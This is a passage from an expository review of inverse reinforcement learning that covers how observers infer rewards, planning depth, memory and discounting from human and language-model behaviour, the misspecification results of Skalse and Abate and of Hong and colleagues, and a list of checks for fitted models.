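For the human data, budgets improved predictions only slightly or made them worse, so these patterns are the main evidence for budgets. The effect of time is the most convincing, because more time directly allows more search. The effect of rating is harder to interpret. Jacob and colleagues learned one way of evaluating positions from about six million moves and used it for every group of players. If stronger players judge positions better but search no further, this model might still fit them with a larger budget.

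### How far ahead people look in a game

An observer can separate judgement from search by fitting both for each person. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a larger version of noughts and crosses in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

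Their planner scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and weighting each kind. It then builds a tree of continuations, extending the most promising line first and dropping moves that look poor. The scores are noisy, and before each move the planner omits some patterns at random. For each person, the researchers estimated the pattern weights, how often patterns were omitted, the size of the tree, the threshold for dropping moves and the noise.

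The probability that such a planner will make a particular move has no simple formula, but the observer can estimate it by simulation. The observer runs the planner repeatedly on the same position until it makes the person's move. If this takes K attempts, then −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of the move's probability. The estimate is 0 if the first attempt succeeds. A search algorithm then looks for the parameters that make all the person's moves, taken together, most probable.

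The fitted model predicted 40.8% of the moves that 40 people made in games it hadn't been fitted to, on a board with up to 36 free squares. The size of its search tree also predicted how long people took to move (a correlation of 0.35), and the squares it searched resembled those people looked at (0.54). Response times and gaze add evidence that moves alone may not provide, because two planners that choose the same moves could still differ in how long they search and where.

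Planning depth here means the length of the best line of play in the fitted tree. Thirty people played five sessions, and between the first and the last their depth increased by about one move and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, enough to win about 63% of games against their earlier selves if there were no draws. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, and a loss of 7 to slightly worse pattern weights. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth increased by about 0.9 moves over 100 games.

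In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, as expected if the measure reflects how much people compute. But they didn't play any better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper.

These estimates are possible because the reward is known. When a player misses a winning sequence, the observer can assume that they wanted to win and didn't see it. If the observer had to infer the reward too, the player might just have liked the square they chose. The pattern weights still leave some ambiguity, since a player who values the right patterns can find a good move without looking far ahead. The researchers could tell changes in weights from changes in depth in simulations, and their results held under several versions of the model.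 They acknowledge that they can't rule out people using patterns missing from the model.

The absolute depth is less certain than the changes in it. The best-fitting depths were 4 to 6 moves, more than people reported and more than earlier studies had found. The model stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice is settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, the estimates fell. The rule's threshold can't be identified from the moves, so the data show that practice increases depth, but whether a particular player looks three or five moves ahead depends on the threshold assumed. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* nevertheless uses the average fitted search, 636 rounds or a depth of about five, as its model of an expert.

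How far people plan ahead also depends on the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compared people's initial plans for collecting gems with those of planners that looked one to eight steps ahead. For each group of problems, the planner that most often fitted best looked exactly as far ahead as the problems required. A person who looks two steps ahead in an easy problem may therefore be able to look much further, in which case an observer who took two steps as that person's limit would predict too many mistakes in harder problems.

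### Agents that forget

People also make poor choices because they forget what they have seen. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent that chooses well given its beliefs, apart from some noise, but forms those beliefs from a faulty memory. At each step, the agent loses each of its past observations with probability θ, then works out what it should believe from those that remain.

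Their test is a T-shaped maze. An object in the bottom room shows which of the two arms at the top holds the reward, and the agent can see only adjacent squares. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the agent looks at the object once and walks to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it looks for longer, because the memory of a single sighting has only a 22% chance (0.6³) of lasting three steps. After five sightings in a row, the chance that at least one memory lasts the next three steps is about 42%. At θ = 0.7, the agent sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At θ = 1, it picks an arm at random without looking.

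These agents learned to act with their own poor memories, so they plan around forgetting the way a sophisticated planner plans around temptation. An agent that overestimated its memory would probably look only once before leaving and then get lost. The observer would need another parameter for how good the agent expects its memory to be, like the expected bias b̂ for present bias.

The observer has to infer both θ and what the agent currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues use a nested particle filter, which keeps a set of possible values of θ and, for each one, a set of possible memories. After every step, the filter simulates forgetting in each memory, computes the resulting belief and calculates the probability of the agent's action given that belief. It then gives more weight to values of θ whose memories make the action more probable.

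In simulations with 100 steps spread over several attempts at the maze, the average error in θ fell to 0.0087, compared with 0.27 for guessing 0.5 every time. By step 45, the error was 90% lower than after the first step. In the paper's detailed example, the observer at first couldn't distinguish θ = 0.4 from θ = 0.6, because both lead to similar actions.

This accuracy partly reflects how much information the observer was given. It had the correct reward, maze, kind of forgetting and level of choice noise, as well as the agent's observations. The true θ was also always one of eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training a policy for a new θ takes a long time, so the researchers had trained one for each of these values in advance. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the method on people, whose memories they expect to be more complicated.

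If the reward also had to be inferred, some of this information would disappear. An agent that instantly forgets everything walks to an arm at random, as does one with perfect memory that likes both arms equally. Reminding the first agent of the object wouldn't help because it would forget again, and the second would gain nothing from any help. In another simulation, Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that used the inferred θ to decide whether and how to help. It rarely intervened when θ was 0.3 or less, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful agents, and more often told those with θ of 0.9 or above where to go.

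### Fitting the parameters of language models

Researchers have begun to fit similar parameters to language models. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the same four-in-a-row game. Many models write out their reasoning before they move, so the researchers could extract the search tree from the text instead of inferring it from the moves. In 9,696 such texts from 14 models, the average maximum depth of the search tree ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves across models.

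They then estimated how much the deeper positions affected the choice. In their formula, a weight of 1 means a model evaluates a move by everything that follows it in the tree, and a weight of 0 means it uses only the position immediately after the move. The fitted weight was close to 0 for every model they analysed. On turns where these two weights predicted different moves and one was right, the weight of 0 was right 1,236 times and the weight of 1 was right 512 times.

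Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the text and had three of the models choose again. The models changed their choice 32% to 60% of the time when all the reasoning about the chosen move was removed. They changed it only 2.5% to 4.5% of the time when the reasoning about the move and its immediate result was restored, and restoring the deeper reasoning made almost no further difference. This is stronger evidence than the fit alone. However, a paragraph about the move itself may already contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead, so deleting the deeper paragraphs could understate their influence.

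The comparison with people is less certain, because people's search depths were inferred from their moves and depend on the stopping rule. The language models were also from the same generation as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and newer ones may use lookahead differently.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, measured memory in a task with a known goal. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player has to identify it after 2 to 15 presses. In the fitted model, evidence loses a fixed fraction of its weight each round. If the fraction is 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago keeps 33% of its original weight. A negative fraction means early evidence counts for more than late evidence. The fraction was close to 0 for the best language models, and in most models that reason step by step, more reasoning moved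 it towards 0 and made the final choice more precise. But the models were still worse than skilled people at choosing which buttons to press.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated discounting from questions about money. It found the future sum that each model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, the discount function at that delay is 1/2. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly, and the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The analysis leaves out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve, and it treats $2,000 as worth exactly twice as much as $1,000.

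*EconEvals* (2025) instead fits one annual interest rate to each model's choices and scores how consistently the model follows it. No single rate fits a hyperbolic discounter at every delay, so a model that discounts this way could be scored as inconsistent. The model also chooses on behalf of a user, so its answers may reflect what it considers good for the user, which may differ from how it weighs delays in its own tasks.

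Of these studies, only the one by Abels and colleagues, in which language models played three games, leaves the reward largely free. It estimates how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The researchers fix the scale of the reward by requiring the absolute values of the main weights to sum to 1. They also tell the model exactly how its partner will play, which makes false beliefs a less likely explanation for its choices.

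The games last between one and five rounds, which helps separate preferences from planning. In the last round there is no future to discount or overlook, so neither the discount factor nor the chance of looking only one step ahead affects the choice. Suppose a model takes too much from a shared stock in the early rounds of a long game. If its choices in one-round games also ignore its partner and the environment, its preferences probably give them no weight. If those choices take both into account, a planning limit is a better explanation.

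Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 written personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. The models' preferences in standard one-off choice tests didn't consistently predict how they played. But models of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict play in the others, which suggests that the fits capture something stable, though not that they separate preferences from planning correctly.

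## When the assumed planner is wrong, and how to check it

Every model of planning leaves something out, so in practice none of the planners the observer considers is exactly the true one. Statisticians call this misspecification. It rarely causes a bad fit, because the observer can usually still explain the behavior by inferring a distorted reward.

Suppose a naive hyperbolic planner with k = 1 and the original gym rewards buys a membership on 73% of visits to the desk and exercises on 27% of visits to the gym. The observer knows that α = 1, that the benefits are worth 30 and that going home is worth 0, and has to infer the other two rewards. Five observers who assume five different planners, all without slips in imagined choices, reach these answers:

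| Assumed planner | Reward for buying | Reward for exercising | Best plan if every step has full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | −31 | Buy, then go home |
| Lookahead n = 1 | 1 | −31 | Buy, then go home |
| Lookahead n = 0 | 1 | −1 | Buy and exercise |
| Sophisticated, hyperbolic | 1 | −16 | Buy and exercise |
| Naive, hyperbolic (correct) | −1 | −16 | Buy and exercise |

All five fit the behaviour perfectly. Inside the gym, the real person gives the benefits half weight, so they count for 15 instead of 30. A patient planner gives them full weight, so the inferred reward includes an extra 15 of dislike for exercise. At the desk, the real person wrongly expects to exercise, which adds 2 to the value of buying. The patient planner expects to go home, so the inferred reward includes 2 of pleasure from buying a membership.

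If the observer also knows that nobody enjoys paying the fee, only the naive planner still fits. Restricting the reward this way exposes the other four errors, because adjusting the reward can no longer compensate for them.

### Late nights and forgotten passwords

Allowing for a bias doesn't help if it is the wrong bias. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. But an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting has to explain why someone who cares mostly about the present would work long nights for a distant reward, and may conclude that the student enjoys them. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

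In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans point out that the observer can also be wrong about what a person knows or which actions they can take. Someone who keeps forgetting their password and resetting it may appear to want to reset it if the observer's model leaves out forgetting. Missing data can have the same effect. Internet records may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam the reading was for, so the student appears to enjoy reading the notes for its own sake.

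Accurate predictions may not reveal that the assumed planner is wrong. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks this person likes boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly, and could easily score higher than one who understands the goal but makes small errors about how the person pursues it.

They also discuss a version in which someone puts the task off until the last possible day. After nine days of data, an observer who assumes optimal planning with noise ends up with an estimate of the reward close to where it started.

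### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless when an observer assumes one of the standard planners. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and finds a reward under which the assumed planner would produce the observed policy. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if this reward has the same best policies as the true one. The stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

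| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong α |
| The economists' version, with preference shocks | No simple description | A wrong scale σ |

An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule can therefore be wrong about the noise in many ways and still find the best policy. This is true, for example, when the person slips on one evening in ten regardless of the stakes, which doesn't follow the rule. It isn't true for the biases discussed here. The hyperbolic gym member usually goes home, even though exercising is best when rewards at every step count equally, so their most frequent action is the wrong one.

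None of the three planners is robust to a wrong discount factor, γ. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct γ doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. The paper measures error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. As long as actions have some influence on what happens next, an observer whose γ differs at all from the person's can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

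A small error in the assumed discount factor γ can lead to bad advice. Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 can accept a deal that brings a reward of 895 now and a loss of 1,000 one step later. The deal is worth 895 − 900 = −5 to them, so at α = 1 they refuse it more than 99% of the time. An observer who knows the later loss but assumes γ = 0.91 infers an immediate reward of 905 from these refusals, since 905 − 910 is also −5. An adviser who later learns the correct γ but keeps the inferred reward values the deal at 905 − 900 = 5 and recommends it.

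The error in γ was only 0.01, but it was multiplied by 1,000. Large rewards that nearly cancel out over time can magnify any error in the discount factor, however small. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how likely each action is to lead to each state. These problems add to the ambiguity that they found even when the observer knows the planner.

They also prove that no planner whose policy changes continuously with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy. At α = 1, someone who values smoking at 0.01 smokes on 50.25% of evenings, and someone who values it at −0.01 smokes on 49.75%. We would need to watch about 60,000 evenings to be fairly sure which of them we were observing. The result is less alarming than it sounds because the error scale ignores the size of the rewards. Confusing these two people counts as the largest possible error, but bad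 advice would do either of them very little harm.

All these results concern the worst case over a wide set of rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards might avoid some of the problems, if the restricted set still contains the true reward. For example, if the observer of the deal had known that the immediate reward was 895, the observer would have had nothing to adjust.

### When small errors stay small

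Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is also negative. It applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed planner, they construct a true planner that is almost identical to the assumed one but leads the observer to a badly wrong reward. The two planners differ only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a person's real biases don't depend on which actions the observer will record.

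Their second theorem limits the damage. Suppose θ is a list of numbers that describes the reward. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the observed actions falls as θ moves away from its best value. If c is above 0, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the reward.

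But c can easily be 0, as it is when the observer has to infer the smoker's rewards for both the evening and the morning. Only the weighted sum of the two rewards affects the smoker's choice, so the observer can raise one and lower the other without changing the fit, and the theorem gives no limit. Hong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a single θ fits best, which Skalse and Abate say is false in most real cases.

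Even when the theorem applies, the limit can be loose. For a planner with the wrong γ, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × error in γ / ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − true γ))

With five actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 50, which is too large to be very informative. The formula is more useful for showing that the limit shrinks in proportion to the error in γ.

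Their experiments support the optimistic interpretation. In small grid worlds, they simulated people who discounted future rewards too steeply or underestimated the chance of slipping. In both cases, smaller errors in the assumed policy went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed planner from near-perfect play towards a model of how these people played.

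In each of these experiments, the reward contained only one unknown number. I think this largely explains why the two groups' conclusions differ. Suppose a patient-looking gym member has γ = 0.9 and the observer assumes 0.91. If only the benefits are unknown, the observer infers 29.7 instead of 30. The error stays small because no second unknown reward can offset the first and magnify it. The effect of assuming the wrong planner therefore depends on how many unknowns the observer allows in the reward.

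### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Another approach is to assume less about how people plan. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider only how far each person falls short of the best possible result. They keep the reward functions under which every person falls short by no more than a stated amount.

For example, suppose two people share the same rewards, and only the benefits of exercise are unknown. The first person goes home from the desk and loses at most 15 by doing so. The benefits therefore can't be worth more than 32, because otherwise buying and exercising would bring a net gain of more than 15. The second person buys a membership and exercises, and loses at most 1, so the benefits must be worth at least 16. Together, the two choices place the value between 16 and 32, without the observer having to decide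 whether either person discounts hyperbolically.

The paper proves that adding people can only shrink the set of possible rewards. It also proves that the set can come close to the right one even if nobody in the data plans well, as long as their behaviour varies enough to rule out the wrong rewards. In some of these cases, methods that assume a noise level for each person, or rank people by skill, keep a fixed error.

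Someone has to supply the stated amounts, and they could be wrong. If the observer had said that the first person loses at most 5, the benefits could be worth no more than 22, which excludes the true value of 30. A higher limit is safer but rules out fewer rewards. A reward function that is the same everywhere always passes the test, because nobody can lose anything under it. The method therefore also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

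### Why a bias can help

A wrong model of a bias makes reward inference less accurate, partly because the bias itself can be informative about the reward. *Human irrationality* explains that how much an observer can learn depends on how much a person's policy varies with their reward. The paper measures this by mutual information, the amount by which seeing the policy reduces uncertainty about the reward. It is 0 for a perfect planner who, like the patient gym member earlier, would do the same thing under every reward the observer considers.

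One of the paper's tests simulates a driver who plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, with four possible rewards that differ in how much the driver values speed. All the drivers who plan 7 steps ahead merge between two other cars. Those who plan 3 or 5 steps ahead also merge there, unless they value speed highly and try to overtake by going off the road. The log loss in the table is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the observer gives to the true reward. The third column converts this back to a typical probability.

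| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four possible rewards, a guess is right 25% of the time, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching the most far-sighted driver. Watching the most short-sighted driver in effect narrowed the four possibilities to two.

The researchers found the same effect in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. After 30 observed actions, seven of the eight biases tested had at least one strength at which the observer learned more about the reward than it did from a perfect planner. This comparison used the best strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the reward harder to infer, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

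These gains require the right model of the planner. When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann planners, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the prior. The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the benefits are worth either 20 or 30, with equal prior probability, and a hyperbolic member for whom they are worth 30 goes home. An observer who knows about the discounting shifts only slightly towards 20, with odds of 1.4 to 1. An observer who assumes a patient planner considers going home unlikely at either value but far less likely at 30, so it favours the wrong value, 20, by about 20,000 to 1.

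An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often still did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of an observer who confused a limited lookahead with a low γ. These tests used only simulated agents because the researchers had no independent way to know what real people wanted.

### Two systems and a donut

Bad advice is most likely when a person's behaviour reflects something they are trying to resist. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models this with two reward functions for one person. System 1, which is fast and automatic, gives a donut a reward of 1 and a kale smoothie 0. System 2, which is deliberate, gives the donut −1 and the smoothie 1. The person maximises the System 2 reward minus the effort of self-control, which is ψ times the System 1 reward they give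 up.

If both snacks are available now, kale is worth 1 − ψ and the donut is worth −1, so the person chooses kale only if ψ is at most 2. The two systems have different discount factors, 0.6 for System 1 and 0.99 for System 2. When the snacks are t steps away, the limit on ψ rises to 2 × (0.99/0.6)^t, which is 3.3 at one step and 5.4 at two. Someone with ψ = 5 therefore chooses the donut now but would choose kale for two steps from now.

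Peysakhovich put such agents on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. Those who started far away took a detour around the donut to reach the kale, while those who started next to the donut ate it. He then fitted a standard model, with a single reward function and the true discount factors, to 50 simulated walks from each starting point. The fit implied that the agents liked donuts, since the model had no other way to explain why the nearby ones ate them. An assistant that used this result would bring donuts to someone trying to avoid them.

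Whether this harms the person depends on which system represents their real interests. Peysakhovich assumes it is System 2. Most dieters would probably accept that assumption, but the walks can't confirm it.

He also tested what happens when the observer knows that there are two systems but gets a detail wrong. In one version, the effort of self-control depends on a System 1 that expects no self-control from the next step onwards. In the other, System 1 takes the person's later self-control into account. The model that assumed the second version ranked the rewards correctly even for agents of the first kind, but the model that assumed the first version failed on agents of the second kind, much as the standard model had. We couldn't have guessed this difference from the models' descriptions, so such tests are worth running.

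### A short horizon can come from scarce data

The opposite mistake is to infer a planning limit that the agent doesn't have. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated perfect planners with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, then inferred their rewards from limited data, trying a range of values for γ in the inference. In all four tasks, a value below 0.99 reproduced the planners' actions best. An observer who took this value as an estimate of the planners' own γ would wrongly conclude that they were short-sighted.

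A lower γ can help because it reduces overfitting. With a long horizon, a mistaken reward in one rarely visited state can change the plan in many other states, while with a short horizon it affects only nearby ones. Xu and colleagues prove a two-part upper bound on the loss from using the inferred reward and γ. The first part comes from errors in the reward. It shrinks as the data grow, but contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The second part comes from planning with too low a γ, and disappears when γ is correct. When data are scarce, the first part dominates and a lower γ gives better results.

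Xu and colleagues chose γ by cross-validation, a common method that fits the model to 80% of the data and picks the value that best predicts the other 20%. This doesn't measure how far ahead the agent looks, though it is a sensible way to get good predictions. Checking whether the estimate changes with more data isn't enough either. In these experiments, the best γ fell sharply at first as data were added, then slowly rose.

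### How to check a fit

The following checks are ordered from least to most demanding. They use the observer's own program and data, except for the fourth, which needs observations from a new situation.

1. Recover known parameters from simulated agents. The observer simulates agents with known rewards and planning limits, produces as much data as the real study has, and runs the inference. The check fails if the estimates are far from the true values, or if intervals that should contain the truth 90% of the time do so much less often. The simulations should include far-sighted agents. If the program finds a short horizon for them too, a short horizon in the real data is no evidence of myopia. They should also include agents whose planner isn't in the model, as in Peysakhovich's tests, to show how far a plausible error moves the reward.

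2. Plot the joint posterior for each pair of parameters. The sign of failure is a ridge, a long band along which the probability hardly changes. The smoker's harm and its weight form one, which is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Halfway between a harm of 3 at full weight and a harm of 30 at a weight of 0.1 is a harm of 16.5 at a weight of 0.55. Their product is about 9 instead of 3, so this average describes someone who would behave quite differently. If there is a ridge, the observer should report the product.

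3. Vary the priors, including their limits. If an estimate follows the prior wherever it goes, it came from the prior. The lower limit of 0.3 on α in the earlier example is of this kind, since raising the upper limit on R from 10 to 100 would lower it to 0.03. A posterior that piles up against a limit is a similar warning, because the best values may lie beyond it.

4. Predict behaviour in a changed environment. Holding back a random tenth of the evenings tests very little, since they resemble the other nine tenths. It is better to hold back a whole kind of situation. Suppose the benefits of exercise arrived at once instead of one step later. The naive hyperbolic member would value exercising at −16 + 30 = 14 and would almost always do it. The patient planner in the first table, with its inferred reward of −31, predicts that they would still exercise only 27% of the time. A sharp drop in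 accuracy like this one suggests that the reward has absorbed an error in the planner. The observer should also score the rare, decisive choices separately, so that 99 boring days can't hide a wrong prediction about day 100.

5. Compare rival planners on the same data. If a rival predicts new situations clearly better, the assumed planner is probably wrong. One of the rivals should be a model that only imitates behaviour, without any reward. If it beats every planner, as it did in the road-crossing and highway studies, then all of them are missing something about how people act. If several planners predict equally well, the data can't choose between them, and the observer shouldn't pick one merely because it is familiar.

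6. Report the reward under each planner that survives, together with the advice that follows from it. Sometimes the advice is the same under all of them, and the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter for that decision. The check fails if the advice changes. In the gym, two of the five planners imply that the person should stay away from the exercise room, and three imply that they should use it. The observer then needs either a new observation, such as what the person does when the benefits come at once, or an outside fact, such as that nobody enjoys paying the fee.
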